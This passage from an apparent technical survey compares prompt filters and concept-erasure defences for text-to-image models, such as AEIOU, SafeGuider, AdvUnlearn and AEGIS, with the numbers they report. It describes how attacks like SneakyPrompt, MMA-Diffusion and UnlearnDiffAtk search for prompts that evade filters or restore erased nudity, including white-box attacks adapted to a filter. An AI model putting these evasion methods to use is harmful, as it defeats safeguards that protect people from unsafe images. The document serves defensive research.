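Comparing the two versions of AEIOU measures what training on attack prompts adds to a filter. Wang and colleagues also tested Latent Guard and GuardT2I on the same prompts. The first four rows of the table below come from their experiments. The last comes from *SafeGuider* (2025), which tested its own filter on separate collections of prompts. JPA, the only method not yet mentioned, searches for alternative wordings much as SneakyPrompt does.

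| Filter | Attack prompts in training | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | JPA | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | None | 77.5% | 24.3% | 59.2% | 45.7% | 63.6% |
| GuardT2I | None | 83.7% | 88.4% | 100% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| AEIOU, second version | None | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| AEIOU, standard | All five methods | 99.9% | 99.0% | 100% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
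| SafeGuider | MMA-Diffusion and a word-substitution set | 98.9% | 97.2% | 100% | not tested | 99.5% |

Wang and colleagues write that robustness against one attack family "does not necessarily imply robustness" against prompts produced by another mechanism. They reason that attacks share a goal but alter different features of the prompt. MMA-Diffusion matches the encoder's vectors, SneakyPrompt and JPA search for other wordings, and Ring-A-Bell and P4D search for prompts that still work on models with safety training. A filter trained to detect traces of one method may therefore miss prompts produced by another.

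Latent Guard's results fit this argument. It caught 78% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts but only 24% of SneakyPrompt's, so a defender who had tested it only on MMA-Diffusion would have greatly overestimated it. But AEIOU's own results do not fit, because leaving every attack prompt out of the training data lowered detection by at most one percentage point, and detection of P4D rose slightly. The SneakyPrompt percentages are consistent with a test set of 103 prompts, which would mean the two versions differed by a single prompt. Wang and colleagues explain that attack prompts and ordinary unsafe prompts have similar meanings inside the encoder, even when they look nothing alike.

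However, the test was easier than it may appear. The ordinary unsafe prompts included NSFW200, a set of 200 explicit prompts released with SneakyPrompt. SneakyPrompt disguises explicit prompts like these, so the second version of AEIOU may have been trained on the undisguised originals of some of its test prompts. The experiment also compares training on all five methods with training on none, so it doesn't show what happens when a defender has prompts from only one method, which is the usual situation after a red-teaming exercise.

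*SafeGuider* comes closer to testing a filter on new attacks. Its filter is a small three-layer network that takes the encoder's vector for the end-of-prompt marker, which combines information from all the words. The network's training and test data came from 9,275 harmless captions, 2,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts and 8,585 prompts that the paper classes as word substitution. The filter missed 2.8% of SneakyPrompt's prompts, 0.5% of P4D's and almost none of Ring-A-Bell's, although its training data included no prompts from these methods. It did worst on the sexual prompts in I2P, missing 5.5%.

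These results are good, but they cover only new search methods, not new kinds of search. The paper sorts attacks into word substitution and the injection of odd tokens, and the training data included both. The paper's measurements of the encoder's vectors suggest that including both mattered. On a scale where 0 means that two groups of vectors have the same distribution, word-substitution prompts scored 0.50 against harmless captions, while token-injection prompts scored 0.99 against the captions and 1.00 against the word-substitution prompts. The two kinds of attack therefore differ from each other at least as much as either differs from harmless text, so a filter trained on one could easily miss the other.

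None of these papers trains a filter on only one family of attacks and then tests it on another. The tests of the embedding-based filters also leave out language-model rewriting attacks, such as FLIRT.

The nearest evidence on that family comes from *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2024), a study of an attack in which a language model hides a harmful request inside a long, innocent story. A small classifier trained on such prompts caught 92% of them in the test. When trained and tested on automatic one-sentence summaries of every prompt, the classifier caught all of the harmful ones. The percentages imply a test with 24 harmful prompts, so the improvement amounts to two prompts. Cooper and colleagues trained and tested on the same attack, and they name this narrow focus as a significant limitation.

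### Attackers who adapt to the filter

All the detection rates so far come from prompts that attackers found without the filter in place. Wang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on AEIOU with 100 target prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4.

In the black-box test, SneakyPrompt succeeded 46% of the time when the only protection was a check for sensitive words, and never when AEIOU was in place. Replacing a few words doesn't change the prompt's overall meaning, so the pattern that AEIOU measures remains.

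In the white-box test, the attacker had a copy of the text encoder and knew how the filter, AEIOU, worked. Wang and colleagues modified MMA-Diffusion to search for prompts that would produce the unsafe picture while keeping AEIOU's score low. The modified attack succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 75% without AEIOU. AEIOU had caught 99.9% of MMA-Diffusion's existing prompts, so it was much less resistant to a new search than that result suggested.

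Yang and colleagues ran a similar attack on GuardT2I and found that evading the filter conflicts with producing an unsafe picture. When they made the search focus more on evasion, the share of prompts that got past the filter rose from 33% to 71%, but the share of those that still produced an unsafe picture fell from 36% to 13%. The overall success rate peaked at 16% with the original number of search steps and reached 24% when they doubled that number, which took about 30 minutes per prompt. Success was still rising with effort, so a more patient attacker might exceed 24%.

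Wang and colleagues then hardened AEIOU by adding 25 of their successful attack prompts to its training data, each with a weight of 50. The white-box attack's success rate fell from 28% to 6%. In the earlier comparison, adding attack prompts from five methods had made almost no difference. For AEIOU at least, the useful training examples were the few that an attacker had found by searching against the filter itself. Prompts collected on an undefended model mostly repeated what the filter had already learned from ordinary unsafe text.

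The improvement has only been shown against the attack that supplied the 25 prompts. SneakyPrompt's success rate was already zero, so testing against it couldn't show whether the improvement carries over to other attacks. The 25 prompts were also weighted to count as much as 1,250 ordinary ones. If the rest of the training set was the same random 2,000 prompts, only about 500 or 600 of those were unsafe, so the new prompts had at least twice the influence of all the other unsafe examples combined. That could make the filter more likely to block anything that resembles them, and the comparison doesn't include the retrained filter's false-positive rate.

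### The cost in blocked requests

Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 0.1% are unsafe. That makes 1,000 unsafe prompts and 999,000 harmless ones. A filter with 95% recall catches 95% of the unsafe prompts, and one with a 1% false-positive rate blocks 1% of the harmless ones:

- Unsafe prompts caught: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Harmless prompts blocked: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Only about 9% of the blocked prompts are unsafe. To block no more harmless prompts than unsafe ones, the filter would need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

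Published false-positive rates give very different totals for the same million prompts:

| Filter and harmless test prompts | False-positive rate | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider, COCO captions | 0.15% | 1,499 |
| SafeGuider, web image captions | 0.70% | 6,993 |
| AEIOU, COCO captions without sensitive words | 0.85% | 8,492 |
| GuardT2I in the *AEIOU* tests, same captions | 7.8% | 77,822 |
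| GuardT2I in the *SafeGuider* tests, COCO captions | 47.7% | 476,123 |

The last two rows both describe GuardT2I, though the two papers may have set its threshold differently. The additional blocking in the stricter test brought little benefit. GuardT2I caught 93.5% of SneakyPrompt's prompts in that test, compared with 88.4% in the other, but it caught a slightly smaller share of MMA-Diffusion's.

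Even the low rates are probably optimistic for a public service. The captions describe everyday photographs, and Wang and colleagues removed any that contained sensitive words. Real users also ask for medical illustrations, battle scenes and classical nudes, which are the requests a filter is most likely to block by mistake.

Training on innocent-looking prompts can make this worse if the defender labels them unsafe, because the filter then learns to treat ordinary words as signs of an unsafe prompt. Suppose this training raises recall from 95% to 97% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. For every million prompts, the filter then catches 20 more unsafe ones and blocks 9,990 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each additional catch.

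Harmless counterparts reduce this problem. Liu and colleagues retrained Latent Guard without the safe versions of its prompts and measured how often it ranked an unsafe prompt above a safe one. The figure fell from 98.5% to 92.2% for plainly worded prompts, and from 90.8% to 58.7%, not far above chance, for attack prompts. The counterparts therefore helped the filter detect attacks as well as handle harmless requests.

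Cooper and colleagues had the language model wrap harmless requests, as well as harmful ones, in long stories, so that a story alone would not mark a prompt as an attack. Of the prompts their trained classifier flagged, 96% were harmful. GPT-4o, which received only two examples and no further training, caught slightly more of the attacks, but only a third of the prompts it flagged were harmful. That works out to GPT-4o flagging about 47 of the 211 harmless prompts, or 22%.

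An image checker allows the operator to use a less strict filter, because it can stop an unsafe picture after a doubtful prompt has passed. In the tests in *SafeGuider*, Stable Diffusion's built-in checker missed 29% of P4D's prompts and wrongly blocked 0.57% of COCO captions. With these rates, and assuming that the two safeguards make independent mistakes, the checker changes the calculation as follows:

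| Filter setting | Unsafe prompts that pass both safeguards | Harmless prompts blocked by either |
|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 1% false positives | 14 | 15,627 |
| 85% recall, 0.1% false positives | 43 | 6,688 |

The second setting is hypothetical, but it illustrates the tradeoff. The less strict filter lets through 29 more unsafe prompts and blocks almost 9,000 fewer harmless ones. The result also depends on the attack. The same checker missed 53% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, and at that rate the less strict filter would let through 80 unsafe prompts instead of 43. Checking images is also slower because the system must generate them first. Yang and colleagues measured 17.8 seconds for generation and 0.06 seconds for GuardT2I.

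A system can also respond to a suspicious prompt without refusing it. SafeGuider removes words from the prompt until its vector counts as safe, while keeping it as close to the original as possible, so a user whose harmless prompt is flagged still receives a picture. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, generate the image and blur only the parts that seem harmful. They argue that refusals also help attackers, since a search program can use each one to learn which side of the filter's boundary a prompt is on. A partly blurred picture reveals less about the boundary, but it still shows the attacker which parts of the request were not blocked. Their experiments use prompts found by earlier attacks, so they don't measure how much harder a new search would become.

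## How does adversarial training make an image model harder to attack?

In adversarial training, a program searches before each training update for an input that makes the current model fail, and the update then corrects that failure. Researchers developed the technique for image classifiers, where the attacker changes pixels. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to text-to-image models in a method called AdvUnlearn. An earlier method, Receler, had trained small add-on modules in the denoiser this way, but the 2024 paper was the first systematic study of how adversarial training affects an image generator.

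Most of AdvUnlearn's experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and successors such as *AEGIS* (2026) aim for more robustness with less loss of image quality. AdvUnlearn is still worth studying in detail because Zhang and colleagues added its components one at a time and measured the effect of each.

### ESD, the erasure method underneath

AdvUnlearn builds on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a concept-erasure method from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. ESD needs only the name of the concept, such as "nudity", and no training pictures. It starts with two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. The frozen copy supplies the target for the noise prediction:

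target = ε₀(∅) − η · [ε₀(c) − ε₀(∅)]

Here ε₀(∅) is the frozen copy's prediction with an empty prompt, and ε₀(c) is its prediction with the concept's name. The bracketed term is how much the concept's name changes the prediction. Normal image generation adds a multiple of this change, whereas ESD subtracts η times the change. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for one value in the image with the empty prompt and 0.5 with "nudity". With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1.

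Training then reduces the squared distance between the target and the prediction of the copy in training, whose weights are θ:

L(θ, c) = average of ‖ε_θ(c) − target‖²

The average is over partly denoised images at different noise levels. The copy being trained generates these images from the concept's name, so nobody has to collect them.

The formula follows from a goal about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted the new model to generate an image x with probability

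P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

The term P_old(c | x) measures how strongly the original model associates the image with the concept. A picture that clearly shows nudity becomes much less likely, while the probability of a picture of a harbour at dusk hardly changes. Bayes' rule rewrites P_old(c | x) as a ratio of image probabilities with and without the concept. The gradient of the log of this ratio corresponds to the difference between two noise predictions.

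The effect also depends on which weights the defender trains. The prompt enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, so training only those layers removes a concept mainly when the prompt names it. This suits removing an artist's style. To remove nudity, Gandikota and colleagues trained the other layers, because many prompts produce nude images without mentioning nudity.

On the 4,703 I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and ESD reduced this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained from scratch on filtered data, still produced 417. Increasing η erases more nudity but also degrades pictures of other subjects. With η = 1, ESD removed 83% of the nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. With η = 10, it removed 92% and lowered the accuracy by 34%.

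Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method, ESD, "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They meant that a user can't simply switch it off, the way they could an image checker. But when Zhang and colleagues attacked ESD with UnlearnDiffAtk, a gradient search, the attack succeeded 73.24% of the time. ESD is still a common baseline. The baselines in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) include ESD and a method that adapts ESD's loss to flow-matching models, a newer type of image generator.

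### Searching and erasing in turn

ESD trains the model on a single text, the concept's name. Other strings of tokens can still steer the denoiser towards the same pictures, and a gradient search is good at finding them. AdvUnlearn therefore replaces the fixed name with an attack on the current model, which gives a problem with two levels:

- Inner search: find the prompt c* near c that minimises the average of ‖ε_θ(c*) − ε₀(c)‖²
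- Outer step: change the weights θ to reduce L(θ, c*)

The inner search varies the attack prompt, c*, while the model's weights stay fixed. It compares the current model's prediction for c* with the original model's prediction for "nudity". If the two are close, the attack has restored the erased concept. The outer step then holds c* fixed and updates the weights using the ESD loss, with c* in place of the concept's name.

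For nudity, the procedure repeats these steps 1,000 times:

1. It puts a random vector, the prefix, in front of the concept's name.
2. It adjusts the prefix in 30 gradient steps so that the current model comes as close as possible to the original model's behaviour.
3. It updates the model once to erase the concept in the presence of that prefix.
4. It discards the prefix and starts again from a new random vector.

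The prefix is continuous, so its numbers can take any value and need not match any token in the vocabulary. A search over real tokens has to jump from one to another, while a continuous search can follow the gradient smoothly through a space that includes every real token and everything in between. But nobody could type the resulting prefix into an image service, and a reviewer couldn't read it. The attacks in AdvUnlearn therefore never become a list of discovered prompts, and each is used for only one update of one model.

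Zhang and colleagues also tried two other ways of attaching the attack during training. One replaced the concept's name with the learned vector, and the other added the vector to the name's embedding. Attacks on the resulting models succeeded 36.63% and 45.07% of the time, compared with 21.13% for the prefix, so robustness depends heavily on the form of the training attack. Part of the prefix's advantage may come from the test, because UnlearnDiffAtk also puts its tokens at the front of the prompt.

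### What each ingredient adds

For the nudity test, UnlearnDiffAtk starts from I2P prompts that lead to clearly nude pictures. According to *CE-SDWV* (2025), which uses the same test, there are 142 such prompts, and the attack adds five tokens to the start of each. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on each hardened model with 40 iterations per prompt, so the attack was adaptive and did not just reuse adversarial prompts found earlier.

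The table converts their success rates into numbers of prompts and adds FID, for which lower is better.

| Method | Part trained | Retained prompts | Attack success rate | Successes out of 142 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | – | 100% | 142 | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | No | 73.24% | 104 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoiser | No | 43.48% | about 62 | 26.48 |
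| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | Yes | 64.79% | 92 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | No | 3.52% | 5 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Yes | 21.13% | 30 | 19.34 |

Plain adversarial training lowered the attack success rate by about 30 percentage points, but it raised FID by 8.3. The model produced less nudity partly because it got worse at generating images in general. ESD does nothing to protect other images, and training on stronger attack prompts moves the weights further from their original values.

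Zhang and colleagues repaired most of the damage with retained prompts, harmless requests that the model should handle as before. FID fell to 19.88, but the attack success rate rose to 64.79%. Most of the apparent success of adversarially training the denoiser had therefore come from damage to the model, since at roughly ESD's image quality the training stopped only 12 more of the 142 attacks than ESD did.

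Moving the training to the text encoder lowered the attack success rate to 21.13% and slightly improved FID. A defender should consider FID as well as the success rate. Ordinary ESD on the text encoder, without adversarial training, allowed only 3.52% of attacks to succeed (fifth row of the table), but its FID of 59.10 is far worse than any other in the table.

The ablations don't show how much of AdvUnlearn's robustness comes from the inner search and how much comes from choosing the encoder, because the table has no row for a text encoder trained with retained prompts but without attacks. The results for different forms of attack suggest that the search matters, since all three versions used the same encoder and retained prompts.

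Zhang and colleagues also used the test attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, to make several design choices. For example, they chose the weight of the retained prompts after comparing attack success rates at different weights. They describe UnlearnDiffAtk as unseen during training. Its prompts were unseen, but its results helped shape the final method, so the 21.13% may be somewhat optimistic even for this attack. Attacks that search in other ways succeeded between 3.52% and 39.44% of the time in the paper's tests.

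### Choosing the retained prompts

The retained set consists of 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object class]". At every update, the procedure draws five of them at random and adds a penalty to the loss:

γ · average of ‖ε_θ(r) − ε₀(r)‖²

Here r is a retained prompt. The penalty grows as the hardened model's noise prediction for an ordinary object moves away from the original model's. For nudity, Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.3. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 made pictures match their prompts better, but it also increased the attack success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%.

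The choice of prompts mattered even more than varying the weights over this range. The object names came from either COCO or ImageNet, another large image collection. A language model then removed prompts that seemed likely to produce nude images, including ones that emphasise attractive clothing or parts of the body.

| Source of object names | Removal of risky prompts | Attack success rate | FID |
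|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 51.41% | 19.09 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 45.07% | 19.10 |
| COCO | No | 38.03% | 18.85 |
| COCO | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Retaining a prompt that is close to the erased concept works against the erasure, because one part of the loss trains the model to keep its old behaviour for that prompt while the other part trains it to remove the same behaviour. With COCO, taking these prompts out of the retained set prevented 24 more of the 142 attacks and increased FID by only 0.49.

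Using retained prompts from COCO does not appear to have given the hardened model an unfair advantage in image quality, even though the FID test also uses COCO captions. In the table, the ImageNet sets have almost the same FID. The COCO prompts did give more robustness, but the reason is unclear.

FID does not capture all of the damage. The CLIP score, which estimates how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 0.311 for the original model to 0.302 for ESD and 0.290 for AdvUnlearn. SalUn, an erasure method that let only 11.27% of attacks succeed, scored nearly the same as AdvUnlearn, at 0.287. Zhang and colleagues present AdvUnlearn as clearly better than SalUn, and its FID is much lower, at 19.34 compared with 33.62. Both models follow ordinary prompts less closely than the original by the CLIP measure.

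Two other methods, ScissorHands and EraseDiff, had even lower attack success rates, 7.04% and 2.11%. But their FIDs were 128.53 and 233.31, and they generated similar-looking pictures whatever the prompt.

### Why the text encoder?

Every text attack reaches the denoiser through the text encoder. If the encoder turns an attack prompt into harmless vectors, the denoiser can stay unchanged and keep its ability to generate images. Zhang and colleagues also note that the encoder has fewer weights than the denoiser, so training it takes less time. They cite earlier evidence that the parts of the model that determine an image's content are concentrated in the encoder.

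For nudity, training only the first few layers of the encoder did not give enough protection, and robustness increased as they trained more layers. For objects and artistic styles, the first layer was enough. These concepts were also easier to erase without damage:

| Erased concept | ESD: attack success rate | AdvUnlearn: attack success rate | AdvUnlearn: FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% | 21.13% | 19.34 |
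| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 16.96 |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 18.06 |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 17.78 |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 17.92 |

After the concept of a garbage truck was erased, a prompt for one in a parking lot produced an empty parking lot. Nudity is harder to separate from other concepts. It is connected with people, clothes, beaches and much of the history of art, so an encoder can't remove it without affecting many other prompts.

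AdvUnlearn would give a developer who releases the model's weights little protection against a determined user. It changes the text encoder but leaves the denoiser able to draw the erased concept, so anyone who has the original encoder can swap it back in. A company that runs the model on its own servers doesn't have this problem, since its users can't replace the encoder.

### A cheaper search

Each update with 30 attack steps took 78.57 seconds on one graphics card. At that rate, 1,000 updates take almost 22 hours. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version with only one attack step:

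δ = δ₀ − α · sign(∇ℓ)

The random starting prefix is δ₀, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the inner search's loss with respect to the prefix. The sign function reduces the gradient to a direction, up or down, for each number in the prefix, and each number then moves by a fixed amount α in its direction.

This reduced the time per update to 12.13 seconds, or about three and a half hours for the whole run. The attack success rate rose from 21.13% to 28.87%, which is 11 more prompts out of 142, and FID rose from 19.34 to 19.92. A developer could reasonably use the fast version to compare settings and the slow one to train the final model.

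A faster search alone could not reduce the time per update much further. If all attack steps take the same time, each takes about 2.3 seconds, and the rest of the update takes almost 10 seconds.

### Moving the encoder to other models

Because AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, a developer can install the hardened encoder in another model that uses the same kind of encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and installed it in three other models without further training.

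| Model | Attack success rate, original encoder | Attack success rate, hardened encoder | FID, original encoder | FID, hardened encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21.13% | 16.70 | 19.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |

The encoder worked at least as well in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is very similar to version 1.4. It helped much less in Protogen and DreamShaper, which differ more from the model it was trained with. In DreamShaper, the attack still succeeded on well over half of the prompts, and FID rose more than it had in the original model.

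The inner search probably explains the difference. It measures success by the noise predictions of Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser, so the encoder learns to produce vectors that are harmless with that denoiser. Another denoiser may turn the same vectors into a nude picture. A developer who installs the encoder in a different model should attack the combination again before relying on it. Continuing the adversarial training with the new denoiser might recover some of the lost robustness, but Zhang and colleagues tested only direct transfer.

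### Training on a stored list instead

A defender with a log of discovered prompts can fine-tune the image model on that log, without any search during training. The difference is easy to see in the quantity that each approach minimises:

- Stored prompts: L(θ, c₁) + L(θ, c₂) + … + L(θ, cₙ)
- Adversarial training: L(θ, c*(θ))

The prompts c₁ to cₙ stay the same throughout training because an earlier search found them on some other version of the model. Once the model resists them, further training on them does little. The attack c*(θ), however, depends on the current weights, so whenever an update stops one attack from producing the unsafe picture, the next search can look for another. The AEIOU prompt filter benefited in a similar way from 25 attack prompts that researchers had found by searching against the filter itself.

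People can read stored prompts and check their labels, and the same list can train both a prompt filter and an image model. The list can also include fluent rewrites by language models, prompts from black-box attacks and requests from real users. AdvUnlearn's inner search, by contrast, needs full access to the model and produces only one kind of attack, a prefix found by gradient search.

The public lists of adversarial prompts are often short. *Concept Steerers* (2025) tests a defence on 142 prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk, 151 from P4D and 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion. One run of AdvUnlearn makes 1,000 attacks, each on a slightly different model.

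*DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests fine-tuning on stored lists of prompts. It is mainly a search method. It trains a language model to write many different prompts that produce unsafe images, instead of improving one prompt at a time. After about 12 hours of training, the language model can write more than 1,000 working prompts in five minutes.

To test the prompts as training data, the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompt lists from different sources, including I2P, P4D, FLIRT, MMA-Diffusion and DREAM. They used Safety-DPO, an algorithm that trains the model to generate safe pictures instead of unsafe ones. They then tried every list on every copy and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of three pictures was unsafe.

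The copy trained on DREAM's prompts had the lowest attack success rate on every list, including lists not used in its training. By this measure, it resisted P4D's prompts better than the copy trained on them. The copies trained on other lists often failed against prompts from a different source, especially DREAM's.

The researchers attribute the result to DREAM's wider coverage of possible prompts. A comparison with FLIRT supports this. On plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 92% of each method's sexual prompts succeeded, but FLIRT's prompts were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.77 compared with 0.50 for DREAM's. Many of FLIRT's prompts were close variations on each other, and fine-tuning on more variations of the same prompt adds little.

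Another possible explanation is that training on DREAM's list damaged the model more, and success rates alone can't rule this out. ESD's results on the text encoder show how low an attack success rate can fall when a model can no longer generate images properly. A fair comparison between the lists would have to hold image quality constant, as Zhang and colleagues tried to do with their retained prompts.

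The test also replayed prompts that the researchers had already collected, so it doesn't show how the fine-tuned copies would withstand a new search. Another experiment with DREAM gives some idea of how much it helps to adapt an attack to its target. A language model trained to attack one concept-erased model succeeded 57.4% of the time when the researchers used it unchanged against ESD. After 50 more training steps against ESD, its success rate was 68.5%. Against three other systems, the same short adaptation raised the rate by 7 to 9 percentage points.

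AdvUnlearn and the DREAM experiment don't show which approach gives the more robust model. They use different versions of Stable Diffusion and different definitions of success, and only AdvUnlearn was tested with a new search after training. In a fair test, researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on stored prompts and train another adversarially, with the same retained prompts and computing time, then run the same new attacks on both.

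DREAM's developers have released about 17,000 of their prompts for testing and safety fine-tuning. They warn in the code repository that the list is static, and that a model which does well on it "is not necessarily safe in general". To account for attackers who adapt, they advise model developers to train DREAM against their own systems.

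## Does a stronger or repeated training attack give a more robust model?

A stronger training attack doesn't reliably give a more robust model. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding an attack to the training helped much less than changing the target, the output the model learns to give in place of the erased concept. There is less evidence on repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and the best-documented example comes from models that don't generate images.

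### Receler: small modules inside the denoiser

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *Receler* to erase a concept even when a prompt paraphrases it instead of naming it. A model edited to erase "car" may still draw a jeep, because the edit changed how the model handles that word but not related ones.

Receler keeps the denoiser's original weights and inserts a small module, an eraser, after each cross-attention layer, where the prompt enters the image. The erasers add only 0.37% to the denoiser's parameters. Training alternates between two steps:

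1. With the erasers fixed, a search adjusts a few continuous vectors placed after the concept's name until the model again predicts the same noise as the original model does for that concept.
2. With those vectors fixed, the erasers learn to steer the prediction away from the concept, using ESD's target.

This is nearly the same search as in AdvUnlearn, which puts its vectors before the name. Receler differs more in how it protects other content. The original model's attention maps show which parts of the picture respond to the concept's name, and the training penalises the erasers for changing anything outside those parts, so erasing a car should leave the street behind it unchanged.

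*AEGIS* compares Receler with other methods, using UnlearnDiffAtk and the same 142 nudity prompts as the AdvUnlearn tests. The attack succeeded on 92 prompts against Receler, a modest improvement on the 104 for plain ESD. It also succeeded on 92 against AdvUnlearn's denoiser version, which protects image quality in a quite different way, but Receler had the better FID (17.26, compared with 19.88).

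### RACE: an attack at a single denoising step

Most of AdvUnlearn's training time goes into its search. In *R.A.C.E*, Kim, Min and Yang (2024) tested whether an attack that needs much less computation would be enough. They built on earlier work that uses image generators as classifiers. Given a noisy picture, the label that lets the denoiser predict the noise best is probably the right one. This works reasonably well even at a single noise level, so an attack might need only one level too.

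Their method, RACE, picks a random denoising step and looks for a small change δ to the concept's embedding c that brings the concept back:

minimise ‖n − ε_θ(z, c + δ)‖², with every number in δ between −0.1 and 0.1

Here z is a noisy version of a picture that shows the concept, and n is the noise in it. The update then trains the denoiser to output ESD's target when it receives c + δ. Before using the attack for training, Kim and colleagues tested it on a model from which ESD had erased nudity, and a single step of the attack restored the nudity.

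They then ran UnlearnDiffAtk against models with and without the added training:

| Erased concept | ESD: attack success rate | RACE: attack success rate | ESD: FID | RACE: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 4% | 19.16 | 20.65 |
| Nudity | 80% | 47% | 18.88 | 25.16 |
| Church | 68% | 38% | 19.68 | 23.92 |
| Parachute | 60% | 38% | 19.72 | 26.42 |
| Golf ball | 16% | 6% | 20.64 | 25.38 |
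| Violence | 79% | 68% | 21.55 | 28.71 |
| Illegal acts | 85% | 80% | 21.50 | 24.87 |

RACE helped least with violence and illegal acts. These categories cover many kinds of images, and a search that stays close to one word's embedding probably reaches few of them.

The nudity result allows a rough test of whether a longer search is worth the extra computation. When Zhang and colleagues added AdvUnlearn's 30-step search to ESD without retained prompts, attack success fell by about 30 percentage points and FID rose by 8.3. RACE's single-step attack lowered attack success by 33 points and raised FID by 6.3. The two papers measured different baselines for ESD, so small differences between these results mean little, but the longer search shows no clear advantage.

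Kim and colleagues also tried two ways of adjusting the tradeoff between robustness and image quality. Penalizing changes to the weights improved FID only slightly, from 25.16 to 24.42, and raised UnlearnDiffAtk's success from 47% to 62%. Erasing "nude", "nsfw" and "bare" along with "nudity" lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success only to 46% and worsened FID to 30.97. P4D's success fell more, from 49% to 42%.

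### STEREO: search first, erase once

In AdvUnlearn and RACE, the updates that expose weaknesses also produce the final model, so damage can build up. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) separates these steps into two stages. The first uses adversarial training only to search repeatedly for embeddings that bring the concept back. The second erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning, with an objective that combines those embeddings with an anchor concept, a harmless reference point that helps to limit damage to the rest of the model.

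*AEGIS* reports that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on only 20 of the 142 prompts after STEREO's training. STEREO's FID was 18.27, about the same as ESD's, but its CLIP score of 0.286 was the lowest of any method compared. The later *SuMa* (2025) also found that STEREO lowers image quality. It reports that STEREO withstands CCE, an attack that searches for embeddings instead of words, while AdvUnlearn and RACE remain vulnerable to it.

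*SuMa* instead maps the erased concept to a close but distinct one, so that a prompt for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck. Attacks succeed against it about as often as against STEREO, and it damages the model less.

### AEGIS: changing the target

AdvUnlearn improves the attack but keeps ESD's target, which steers the model away from one word. The AEGIS paper argues that this target is why AdvUnlearn stays vulnerable. It compares the model's noise predictions for "nudity", "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". In the original model, the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were similar, and those for the other three words were further away. After ESD erased "nudity", the predictions for the first two words changed a lot, but those for the other three changed little. Even without an attack, 20% of the test prompts still produced nudity after ESD, and 15% did after AdvUnlearn.

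The proposed explanation is that "nudity" lies near the edge of a cluster of related meanings. Moving the model away from that one word leaves much of the cluster in place, so an attack can still find a prompt near the centre. This hypothesis is based on a small sample of five words, but it led to a change that the developers could test directly.

AEGIS searches for a vector c′ that represents the concept better than its name does, and puts it into ESD's formula:

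target = ε₀(∅) − η · [ε₀(c′) − ε₀(∅)]

The search for c′ minimises the sum of two distances:

‖ε₀(c′) − ε_θ(c)‖² + ‖ε₀(c′) − ε₀(c)‖²

The first distance keeps c′ close to what the current model predicts for "nudity", and the second keeps it close to what the original model predicts for the same word. Because c′ changes as training changes the current model, the target keeps steering the model away from whatever it still draws in response to "nudity".

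To separate the effect of the target from that of the attack, the developers tested all four combinations with UnlearnDiffAtk:

| | ESD's fixed target | Optimised target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack during training | 76.05% (ESD) | 26.06% |
| Attack during training | 64.79% (AdvUnlearn) | 5.63% |

Adding the attack alone stopped 16 of 142 prompts, while changing the target alone stopped 71. The attack was more useful once the target had improved, stopping 29 of the 37 prompts that still worked. A better search therefore helps, but a poor target limits how much the model can learn from it.

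The four-way test doesn't report image quality, so some of the improvement could come from damage to the model. The complete version of AEGIS guards against this by penalising the distance between the new weights and the original ones. It also cancels part of any erasing update that would move the weights further away. The cancelled share starts at zero and grows, so erasure takes priority early in training. This protection requires no retained prompts. With it, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 12 prompts instead of 8, and FID was 17.43, better than ESD's.

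Removing one component at a time gave the same ranking. The attack success rate rose from 8.45% to 52.11% without the optimised target, to 26.24% without the adjustment to the updates, and to 9.93% when COCO prompts replaced the weight penalty.

AEGIS uses a much shorter search than AdvUnlearn. At each update, it takes one step for the attack and one for c′, then carries both vectors over to the next update.

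### The methods under the same attack

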